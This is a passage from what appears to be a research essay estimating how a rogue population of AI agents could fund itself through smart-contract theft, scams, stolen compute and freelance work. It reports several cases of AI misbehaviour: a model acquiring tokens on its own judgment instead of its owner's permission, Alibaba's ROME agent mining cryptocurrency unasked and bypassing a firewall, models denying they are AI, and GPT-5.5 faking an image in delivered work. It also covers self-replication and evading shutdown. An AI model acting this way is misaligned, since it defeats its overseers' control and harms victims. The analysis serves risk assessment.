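The incident is weak evidence about whether an agent could support itself. The model did not defeat any security, the tokens could not have paid for an hour of compute, and it sought them for a task that OpenAI had set. Its reasoning relied on the tokens being worthless, so it might not have taken real money. OpenAI's report still treats this reasoning as the main risk, because the model relied on its own judgment about harm instead of the owner's permission.

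### Whether the flaws will run out

Defenders can run the same AI models as thieves, so they might use up the supply of flaws as miners use up the diamonds in a riverbed, but Gervais and Zhou doubt that defenders can afford to keep up. In their model, a defender who reports a flaw earns a bounty of 10 percent of the money at risk, while a thief takes all of it. The defender therefore needs a flaw that puts $60,000 at risk to break even, while the thief needs only $6,000. Stealing $100,000 pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for reporting the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

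This comparison applies to outside bounty hunters. A contract's owner is in a much better position, because the owner stands to lose the full amount and has only one contract to check. Suppose one contract in 1,000 has a flaw that somebody would exploit, and a $3 scan reliably finds it. The scan is then worth buying for an owner whose contract holds more than $3,000, half the minimum for a thief with one competitor.

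But many contract owners are hard to reach. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one flawed contract and found no way to contact those of the other. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested were also worse at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. The best scores were 23.4 percent for repairing and 43.7 percent for exploiting. Most of the work of finding and fixing flaws is therefore best done before a contract goes live, when the developer can still change it freely and it holds no money to steal.

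Flaws often used to go unexploited for weeks. Gervais and Zhou could measure how long the flaw had existed before the attack in about half of their cases, and in half of those it was more than 24 days. They estimate that A1 with o3-pro would have beaten the historical attacker 46.5 percent of the time if it had started immediately, and 21 percent of the time after a week's delay. These estimates assume that past attackers had no such tool. Now that both sides have one, flaws that a model can easily find probably don't last nearly as long.

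But developers renew the supply of exploitable flaws by publishing new contracts, whereas a diamond field is not replenished. Suppose they add 100 flaws a month, and thieves and defenders together find a tenth of the existing ones each month. The number of undiscovered flaws settles at 1,000. If scanning improves so that they find half each month, it settles at 200, but they still find 100 a month. Faster scanning therefore reduces the number of undiscovered flaws, but thieves' long-run income changes only if developers publish fewer flaws or defenders find a larger share.

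Better models can also make old contracts worth searching again. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that human hackers ignored many poorly protected systems because attacking them cost more than it would bring in. Language models lower this cost, much as cheaper machinery lets a mining company work poorer ore. Each new generation of models might therefore bring a short boom while scanners go through years of existing contracts, then a long period of competition over new ones. A rogue population that started during the boom could build up savings, but a later one would have to live on whatever other scanners missed.

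## Scams and fraud

Fraud seems to be the online income most like diamonds dug from riverbeds. It requires no coding skill, and there are far more people with savings than smart contracts with flaws. Scammers can also take money from the same victim more than once, unlike from a drained smart contract. However, the most profitable forms of fraud have so far required a great deal of labor.

### What victims lose

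People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The figure comes from about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3. Fraud accounted for 45 percent of the complaints and $17.7 billion of the losses. The average loss differed enormously from one type of crime to another:

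| Type | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |

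In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and gets a company to pay into the wrong account. In phishing, criminals send messages posing as a bank or another trusted organization to obtain passwords or card numbers. Cryptocurrency investment fraud caused the largest losses of any scheme, at $7.2 billion. Victims send coins to a fake trading platform that displays invented profits, and when they try to withdraw their money, the scammers demand taxes and fees.

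A newcomer could not expect to earn anything like these averages, which leave out nearly everyone who ignored the scammer. Scammers also have to pay for staff, accounts and money laundering, and banks sometimes stop the payment. In 3,900 cases in 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze money soon after a transfer, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58 percent.

The totals also depend on what victims say they lost. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) describes a survey of 4,917 Americans in which one person claimed a doubtful loss of $485,000. Including that answer would have raised the estimate of national identity theft losses from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. The FBI adds up complaints instead of scaling up a sample, so an exaggerated loss counts only once. But its totals leave out an unknown number of victims who never report the crime, as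 CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* notes. True losses could therefore be higher than the official figure, even though a newcomer would probably earn much less than that figure suggests.

### Scam compounds and their armed patrons

Much of the investment fraud comes from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates force trafficked people to chat with victims. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia might be working in online scams under coercion. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites across Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines and interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 2025).

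The insiders described a scam called romance-baiting, which has three stages. Workers first send many casual messages, such as texts to a "wrong number", and drop anyone who seems poor or wary. Over the next weeks or months, they build a friendship or romance with the remaining targets. Senior staff then take over and persuade them to invest.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff, or roughly 260 people, worked on the first two stages, writing messages. The other 40 handled management, the final stage, laundering and technical work. The equipment is cheap by comparison. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a trading website cost a little over $200, and the identity papers for a social media profile cost $70 to $100. The main barrier to entry is therefore the need to recruit, house and control a workforce.

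Armed groups in Myanmar already take a share of the income from scams. In May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Karen National Army, a militia near the Thai border, accusing it of leasing land to scam operators and selling them electricity. The militia grew out of a border force allied with Myanmar's army, so it is not strictly a rebel group. But it earns money much as rebels do when they control the land around a mine and charge the miners.

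The militia can do this because a compound stays in one place. The victims are spread across the world, but the workers, dormitories and generators are behind one fence, and whoever controls the surrounding area can protect them or shut them down. If software did the workers' job, the syndicate could run it from rented servers in another country and would no longer need the land, so the militia would have much less to tax.

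### Replacing the workers

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onward, and all of them reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, or had the model translate and polish their own replies. Some syndicates were testing systems that let one worker hold several conversations at once, but no insider described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main reason they gave was that trafficked labor was still cheaper than a commercial model.

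A syndicate can use captive workers or software, but a rogue agent has only software. It profits only if its takings exceed its compute bill. As an invented example, suppose each target takes an hour of computing a day for two months, at $1 an hour, and one target in 200 eventually pays. Each success then costs about $12,000. That is far below the average reported loss, but the agent has to spend most of the money before it receives anything, which is an obstacle if it has no savings.

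Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the workers' job by having 22 volunteers each text two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed that both were human. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made small typing errors, waited before answering and sometimes started conversations. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

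The 22 volunteers gave the AI partner significantly higher trust scores than the human partner. About ten of them (46 percent) installed the AI partner's app, while about four (18 percent) installed the human partner's. Volunteers also sent the AI partner 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One briefly suspected that the partner was an AI but accepted the excuse that it was typing between work projects.

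The experiment probably overstates how well AI compares with experienced scammers, because the human partners were novices. The two partners also recommended different apps, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment could not measure how many strangers would have ignored the first message. However, the models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than those of late 2026.

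*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence on persuasion, with 18,978 conversations and better human opponents. The AI systems changed people's views on political issues more than any group of humans in the study did, beating ordinary people by 8.2 percentage points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points.

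In a further experiment, people chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The difference had disappeared when the researchers offered another chance to donate four and a half months later. That might matter to a scammer who needs a victim to keep investing for months, but it would not matter to one who gets paid the same day.

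People gave small amounts to a real charity from money they had just received, so the results do not show how many would send their savings to a stranger. People could also hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information, which is more worrying for fraud. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with the feeling that the partner had lied.

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. An agent posing as a lonely human has to write at roughly that length and speed, because long, instant replies would give it away. It might therefore be only about as persuasive per conversation as a very good human.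 That would still change the business a lot, because a syndicate cannot staff a compound with champion debaters, but an agent can start another copy of itself whenever it can pay for the compute.

AI companies could still cut off an agent that rents a commercial model if they noticed what it was doing. Gressel and colleagues gave three companies' models a human persona and repeatedly asked each one whether it was an AI, and the models denied it every time. Three common content filters also failed to detect 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, flagging only a few, and those for innocent remarks. The early stages of the scam consist of friendly talk, so a filter that checks individual messages has little to detect.

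The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of total losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this. The bureau's examples, such as cloned voices, fake celebrity videos and scripted conversations, all involve criminals using AI as a tool. Neither these cases nor the insiders' accounts are evidence of an agent committing fraud to pay for its own upkeep. Such a case could be hard to recognize, though, because victims who believe they are talking to a person can't report that it was an AI agent.

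### Why easy fraud pays badly

If AI removes the need for a large workforce, more people and agents can enter the business. Herley and Florêncio argue that easy entry makes phishing unprofitable. They treat phishing as an open-access resource, like fish in the open sea. The pool of money to steal shrinks as phishers work, because victims become more careful and banks improve their defenses.

In their model, $E$ is the total effort of all phishers, which can be measured in hours, and $H(E)$ is the amount they can go on stealing in each period at that level of effort. As effort increases, $H$ rises at first and then falls. An hour costs $a$, which is mostly the money a phisher could have earned doing something else. New phishers keep arriving as long as the average hour brings in more than it costs, so entry stops when

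$$\frac{H(E)}{E} = a$$

At that point the phishers' total income equals their total costs, and the average phisher earns no more than they could in another job. A single operator who controlled the whole business would put in much less effort, choosing the level that maximizes profit, $H(E) - aE$.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Let $H(E) = 100E - E^2$, with effort in thousands of hours and income in thousands of dollars:

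| Cost of an hour | Who decides | Hours worked | Money stolen | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | One operator | 40,000 | $2.4 million | $1.6 million |
| $20 | Anyone can enter | 80,000 | $1.6 million | $0 |
| $10 | One operator | 45,000 | $2.48 million | $2.03 million |
| $10 | Anyone can enter | 90,000 | $0.9 million | $0 |

A single operator makes more money when an hour of work costs less. But if anyone can enter, the lower cost attracts so many newcomers that phishers as a group steal less than before. Herley summed up the argument in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* by saying that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs". Whoever automates first profits only until others copy the method. Herley and Florêncio give the example of English privateers, who made unusually high profits from raiding Spanish and French ships after 1625, until competition removed the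 excess within four years.

Their estimate of the phishing business in 2008 was correspondingly small. They took 165 million American web users and assumed that 0.37 percent typed a password into a phishing site each year, that half of these had an account broken into, and that each of those lost $200:

$$165{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0037 \times 0.5 \times \$200 \approx \$61 \text{ million}$$

Herley and Florêncio's total was about a fiftieth of a widely quoted estimate. Their total comes to about $540 each when divided among the 113,000 participants other researchers had counted in one underground market. Herley and Florêncio warn that it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

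The table of reported losses partly fits this argument, since phishing is the easiest of the five crimes to enter and has by far the lowest average loss. However, phishing is often the first step in another fraud, so some of its proceeds may appear under other crimes.

Investment fraud does not yet look overcrowded. Between 2023 and 2025, complaints about it to the FBI rose by 84 percent, while the average loss rose slightly, from about $115,500 to $118,500. If scammers were using up the supply of victims, we would expect the average loss to fall, or at least total losses to stop growing. One likely reason is that few newcomers can set up a compound with hundreds of workers and a laundering operation. Replacing the workers with AI agents would remove part of this barrier. Investment fraud might then become more like phishing, with more lootability but less rent for each participant after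 a profitable period for the first to automate.

Copies of one agent could avoid some of this crowding by dividing up the targets, as they could with smart contracts, and by limiting their total effort, as a single operator would. But this works only if no one else targets the same victims. Suppose the population in the example stops at 40,000 hours when an hour costs $20. The average hour brings in $60, so outsiders join until the total reaches 80,000 hours and the average falls back to $20. The population then only breaks even despite limiting its effort, and the outsiders take the rest of the revenue.

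Coordination therefore stops copies from competing with each other but not with everyone else. To keep its rent, a population would need something its competitors lacked, such as a better model, cheaper compute or a way to keep them out. Stolen compute would give it lower costs than a scammer who pays for compute, so it could stay profitable after others had dropped out. That advantage would last only until its competitors started stealing compute too.

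### Getting the money out

For criminals who broke into bank accounts, keeping the money was harder than stealing the password. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, trace this difficulty to an American rule that makes banks refund customers for unauthorized transfers. Because a customer can always deny having made a transfer that needs only a password, banks make sure they can reverse it. A thief who sends the money straight to their own account will probably lose it and may also reveal who they are.

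The usual solution was a money mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on. Many mules believed they had found a real job working from home. Suppose a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, and the bank cannot reverse that transfer. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes $9,000 back from the mule. The mule then owes $8,100, the same amount the thief gained.

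Mules were much scarcer than stolen passwords. Florêncio and Herley cite an industry estimate from 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each one the available mules could handle. Most mules made a single transfer before the bank froze their account. Sellers offered stolen logins for 5 percent of the account's balance or less, which suggests that most of the value lay in emptying the account. An AI agent very good at stealing passwords would therefore have added little to criminals' income.

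People who sold counterfeit drugs, watches and software through spam email had a similar problem. They could replace a blocked web address for less than a dollar and choose from thousands of hosting companies, but their customers paid by card, and few banks would knowingly handle the payments. In a large sample of spam from around 2010, three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the advertised goods. A seller who lost a bank needed days or weeks to arrange another, so closing sellers' bank accounts could do more damage than taking down their websites.

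Cryptocurrency has eased both bottlenecks. The FBI linked it to $11.4 billion of the losses in 2025, more than half the total. In an investment scam, the victim buys coins and sends them to the scammer, in effect doing the mule's job, and no bank can reverse the payment. The scammer still has to keep the coins from being traced and frozen, but syndicates have managed this on a large scale. According to Gressel and colleagues, more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through accounts linked to scams in four years.

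This makes fraud income more portable but shifts some of the interdiction to before the victim pays. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI identifies people who are being drawn into cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. It reached 3,780 victims in 2025, 78 percent of whom did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, equal to only about 3 percent of the year's reported losses to such scams. Platforms can also keep scammers from reaching people by checking the identity of new accounts, though the compounds' trade in purchased identities suggests that these checks only make scams more expensive to run.

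Other frauds still need people to act in the physical world. In about 725 complaints in 2025, with losses of $312 million, scammers sent couriers to collect cash or gold from victims. A software agent would have to hire a courier and trust them not to steal the cash or gold. For any fraud that starts with a bank transfer, it would also need money mules to send it the proceeds as cryptocurrency, since it cannot collect cash at a counter.

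Recruiting mules means persuading strangers by text, which AI does well, so agents might ease this bottleneck too. At a running cost of $168 a week, a single payment of $8,100 would fund one copy for about 48 weeks, so a handful of copies could cover their costs with an occasional mule. A population of 10,000 copies would spend $1.68 million a week and, if each mule made only one transfer of that size, would have to recruit more than 200 new mules every week.

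## Stolen computing power

An agent that steals compute can use it directly, so it doesn't need to launder money or recruit a money mule. Stolen compute is what economists call income in kind, meaning goods or services received instead of money. An agent that needs $168 worth of compute a week and steals all of it is as well off as one that earns $168 and pays it to a hosting company.

Rebels, too, can live partly on income in kind, and an army that takes food from villages and rifles from defeated soldiers needs less cash. But a rebel can carry a captured rifle across the country or store grain for the winter, whereas stolen compute stays on its owner's machine, and nobody can save an unused hour of processing for later. Stolen compute is more like a farmhouse occupied by soldiers, who can't save up nights of shelter and have to leave when the owner comes back with help.

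Compute therefore fits the diamond model poorly. Unlike a diamond, stolen compute loses value while the thief looks for a buyer, and its owner can switch it off. But agents can run copies of themselves on the machines they steal, so their population can grow without any savings.

### Taking over servers

The main evidence that models can do this comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the address of a server running a website with one deliberate weakness. The agent had to break in, transfer a model to the server and start it. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

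| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task, as Qwen3.5-122B did in 77 of 124 runs. The Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so their results measure how well they can install a different model. Progress was fast. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6 came out nine months later.

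In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single prompt. The model copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy then copied itself to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Such chains would often break, however. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9 percent at the second step and 6 percent at the third.

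The targets were much easier than most real servers. They had no intrusion detection or other layers of defense, and they stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. They also had the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) that these models need, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are suitable, reachable and vulnerable.

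A rough calculation shows how rare such servers could be before a population died out. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Suppose a copy keeps a stolen server for 10 days, or 240 hours, and can make one break-in attempt an hour. It replaces itself if more than one attempt in 240 succeeds. That threshold is far below the success rates in the table, but those attempts all started with a known vulnerable target. A copy that spends every hour on break-ins also has no time to earn money for anything it can't steal.

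An AI agent that can obtain computing power may not be able to keep it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that leading models did well at obtaining compute, for example by using a provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and maintain access. Air and colleagues' results suggest that the copying has become much easier, but they ended the chain after the third copy, and no owner was trying to remove the copies.

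Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus that also uses stolen computing power, built by a team from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. The virus runs its AI model on the GPUs of the computers it infects and uses the model to work out how to infect more.

### Taking over household devices

Servers with GPUs are scarce, but many household devices are poorly protected. Zhou and Freeman, whose team at Anthropic tests models for dangerous abilities, studied whether a population of AI agents could run on such devices instead. They tested each part of the process separately.

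In one test, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so each box held a piece of the model and passed its results to the next. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is about three quarters of an English word.

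Zhou and Freeman also found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware, from a small hobbyist computer to a Mac and a powerful graphics card, according to 爱范儿's *AI学会「寄生繁殖」了，Anthropic 用 15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026). When each instance left notes and code for the next, the success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent in later ones. Access to a stronger model for help made little difference, because the small model often couldn't identify what help it needed.

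The last test combined the steps on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, installed a working model on all eight in four of five trials. But as 林 (2026) points out in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*, GLM-5.2 itself ran on an outside server, and the model it installed was much smaller. Three smaller models given the same test did not install a working model on any device.

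No model in these tests copied itself from one household device to another. Zhou and Freeman extended a past trend in general ability to forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, but the ability to replicate may not improve at the same rate. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had not protected the devices with passwords.

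The open access is fairly realistic. 林 cites the security group Unit 42, which found that some real TV boxes leave the factory with the same entry point open and that criminals use it. Kurtzer's point about the instructions is stronger, because the tests measured whether a model could spread when told to and provide no evidence that one would do so without being told.

### What stolen compute is worth

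A machine's rental price is a reasonable measure of what an agent saves by stealing one. Air and colleagues report that in May 2026 an Nvidia A100 datacenter processor rented for $1 to $2 an hour, and a pair of the newer H100s for $5 to $8, or $2.50 to $4 each.

Household devices are worth almost nothing by comparison. Kimwolf, a botnet or network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million, mostly TV boxes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that a network of this size would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s. One H100 therefore does the work of roughly 50,000 boxes:

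$$\frac{40 \times \$2.50}{2{,}000{,}000} = \$0.00005 \text{ per box per hour}$$

At the higher price of $4, the result is $0.00008. If the agent keeps the machine for 10 days, it saves the following amounts:

| Stolen machine | Value per hour | Value over 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| One TV box | Less than 0.01 cents | 1 to 2 cents |
| 15 TV boxes running one copy | About 0.1 cents | 18 to 29 cents |
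| One A100 | $1 to $2 | $240 to $480 |
| One H100 | $2.50 to $4 | $600 to $960 |
| Two million TV boxes | $100 to $160 | $24,000 to $38,400 |

At this rate, a $55 TV box provides 44 to 70 cents' worth of compute a year. 爱范儿 estimates that two million boxes could still run about 133,000 copies, at 15 boxes per copy, but each copy would be extremely slow.

How much a copy on 15 boxes could earn depends on whether its work can wait. At 0.39 tokens a second, it could write about 25,000 words a day. A 54-word reply, the average length for debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, would take about three minutes, plus the time to read the other person's message. That is fast enough for a romance scam. But if finding a flaw in a smart contract required 100,000 tokens, the search would take about three days, and a competitor with an H100 would almost certainly finish first.

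Slow processing also limits how quickly the population can grow. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a 9-billion-parameter model running on TV boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to set up one new copy, according to 爱范儿. Air and colleagues' agents needed 30 to 60 minutes on GPU servers.

A hijacked TV box may be worth more for its internet connection than for its processor. Some services route customers' traffic through household connections so it appears to come from an ordinary home. An agent could use such connections itself, for instance to open accounts on websites that block traffic from datacenters.

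### Turning compute into money

An agent can turn stolen computing power into portable income by mining cryptocurrency, or doing calculations for a network that pays in new coins. An agent has already done this without being asked. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were training an agent called ROME when the company's cloud firewall detected suspicious traffic from their servers, including some that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

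The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept recurring at irregular intervals, they compared the alert times with ROME's logs. The traffic had occurred while ROME was running code, and the logs contained the commands that had caused it. ROME had diverted GPUs from its own training to mining, and in one case it had connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass the firewall's protection against incoming traffic. None of its tasks called for either action.

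ROME's mining is better evidence about how agents behave than about their economics. *Let It Flow* attributes the mining to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and can also produce behavior nobody intended. Alibaba was already paying for the compute ROME ran on, so ROME had no running costs to cover, and the incident does not show that an agent would use mined coins to buy itself a server.

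Mining is also a poor way to make money from GPUs. Anyone can rent an A100 and mine with it, so competition should keep mining income from staying above the rental price. That price is roughly the most a thief could earn by mining. For two million TV boxes, the limit is $16,800 to $26,900 a week, enough for 100 to 160 copies at $168 each. An agent that needs compute does better by running on the stolen machine than by mining on it and spending the coins on another.

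A thief can also steal the login to a company's cloud account and rent machines at the company's expense. The thief then doesn't have to find a vulnerable server with the right processor, because the provider has plenty. For example, if an agent used a stolen account to rent 10 H100s over a weekend, it would get 480 hours of processing worth $1,200 to $1,920. But the charges would appear on the company's bill, and the provider could stop all 10 machines at once by suspending the account.

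Stolen logins to AI companies' models would give an agent access to a much stronger model than it could run on hijacked devices, without having to store any weights. However, the agent would depend on a company that handles every request and can cut it off.

A stolen login is easier to sell than the computing power it gives access to, because the thief can send the login to a buyer anywhere. The buyer would pay only for the time the login is likely to keep working. As with stolen bank logins, most of the value would probably go to whoever could use the account before its owner noticed.

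### Neglected devices and closely watched processors

The four tests for lootable income give different results for each kind of stolen compute:

| Test | Household devices | Datacenter processors | Cloud accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers to entry | Low for a break-in, higher for running a model | High, because few are both reachable and vulnerable | A working login |
| Portability | Very low | Very low | Low for compute, high for the login |
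| Labor needs | No human helpers, but many devices per copy | No human helpers | No human helpers |
| Vulnerability to interdiction | Low for each device, higher if internet providers act | High once the owner notices | High, because one suspension ends everything |

Stolen computing power is most like a lootable resource in the labor it requires, because an agent can take over a computer without dealing with a person. It is least like one in portability, since only a login, mined coins or the agent itself can leave the machine.

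More valuable computers tend to be better guarded, because a company that pays thousands of dollars a month for a GPU has a reason to check what it is doing. An intruder also leaves signs, such as heavy GPU use and transfers of very large files. The copies of Qwen3.5-122B took up about 119 gigabytes each. But such transfers are routine at a company that works with AI, so they may not attract attention. There is disagreement about how many datacenter processors rogue agents could hold at once.

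The owner of a TV box has much less reason to check for intruders, because the box can keep playing videos while somebody else uses its computing power. A population of agents spread over such boxes also couldn't be shut down from one place. Suspending one account or seizing one server would leave nearly all of it running, and defenders would have to clean up the boxes one by one, each supplying only a few cents' worth of compute.

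Internet providers are in a better position than owners to stop a spreading model. Stanciuc notes that the model would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, which providers could detect and then quarantine the infected customers. There is some evidence that quarantine works. 林 describes a 2019 study of 220 customers with devices infected by Mirai, an earlier botnet program. Among customers whose provider notified them and limited their connections to websites with cleanup instructions, 92 percent of the infections disappeared within 14 days. Customers who only got an email did no better than those who heard nothing.

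Whether that would be fast enough depends on how quickly the agents spread. If infections disappear at a steady rate and 8 percent are left after 14 days, the population has to multiply by 12.5 in that time to replace its losses. With $d$ as its doubling time in days when nobody interferes, it holds its size when

$$2^{14/d} = \frac{1}{0.08} = 12.5$$

This gives a break-even doubling time of about 3.8 days, above which the population would shrink. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of "days", which could be above or below that threshold.

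The calculation understates the effect of quarantine in one respect, because a restricted device may be unable to spread the infection even before its owner cleans it. But the Mirai study covered customers whose provider had already identified them as infected. A rogue population would be spread across many providers and countries and could keep growing wherever nobody was looking for it.

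## Freelance work and other legal earning

An AI agent that can write code or edit a video could sell its work instead of stealing. The buyer pays willingly, so no victim calls the bank and no investigator traces the payment. The agent also needs no money mules and can move its earnings as easily as any other business.

Legal work still fits the criteria for lootable income poorly. Freelance platforms and payment companies usually want to know which person is behind an account, which is a barrier to entry. They can also close the account and hold its balance, which makes the income easy to interdict. The larger problem is that legal work mostly pays a wage, not rent, because any company can run the same kind of agent openly and compete on price.

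### Finishing a job is not making a profit

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a test of agents' freelance ability. It uses 240 real projects from professionals on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, including floor plans, animated advertisements and jewelry designs. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

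The average project is worth $632.60, as Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports. Multiplying this by the success rate gives a rough idea of what an agent could expect to earn per attempt. The researchers also capped how much each agent could spend on a project:

| Agent | Projects completed acceptably | Expected income per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
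| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

If every agent had spent up to its cap, only Opus 4.8 would have made a profit, of less than $3 per project. Actual costs were probably lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the newer models' caps high enough for most projects to finish without reaching them. But income could also be lower, because the median project is worth $200, and at that price Fable 5 would earn an average of about $32 per attempt.

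An agent could improve these odds by taking only the jobs it does well, if it could tell which those were. Human judges accepted 6.25 percent of GPT-5.5's work, but an automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace them accepted 17.9 percent. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own, badly malformed 3D model. An agent with similar judgment would deliver a lot of bad work believing it was good. At Fable 5's success rate, five clients in six would be unhappy, and few freelancers could keep their accounts with reviews like that.

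Models look much stronger on software. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, new software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On the Remote Labor Index, where the average project took a professional 28.9 hours, agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones, and they still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. The time a job takes a human is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do it, so METR's result is not a reason to expect a success rate near half on the index.

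Fable 5 is no longer the newest model, and its successors may score higher. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Agents in business

An agent can also sell products. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine, partly to measure whether AI could acquire capital, as it would need to in many dangerous scenarios. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and never recovered.

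Results in the simulation have since improved greatly. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, GPT-6 Astra turns $500 into an average of $15,515 over a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives an estimate of $63,000 for a strong human strategy, so agents still have a lot of room to improve.

The score doesn't include the cost of running the model, which writes 60 to 100 million tokens per simulated year. At an assumed price of $25 per million, those tokens would cost $1,500 to $2,500, and the business would still make money. But the simulation also gives the agent a machine, a storage room and a steady supply of customers.

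Real shops have been harder for agents to run. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop for Anthropic's employees. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. The second phase used better models. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that leading models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. Andon Labs handed a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to agents in April 2026, but both were still losing money that September because of rent and staff wages.

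An online business avoids both of those costs, so it is a better comparison for a rogue agent. On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs had three leading models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, lists what each business received, including a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. After 77 hours all 15 had lost money. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* work out as follows:

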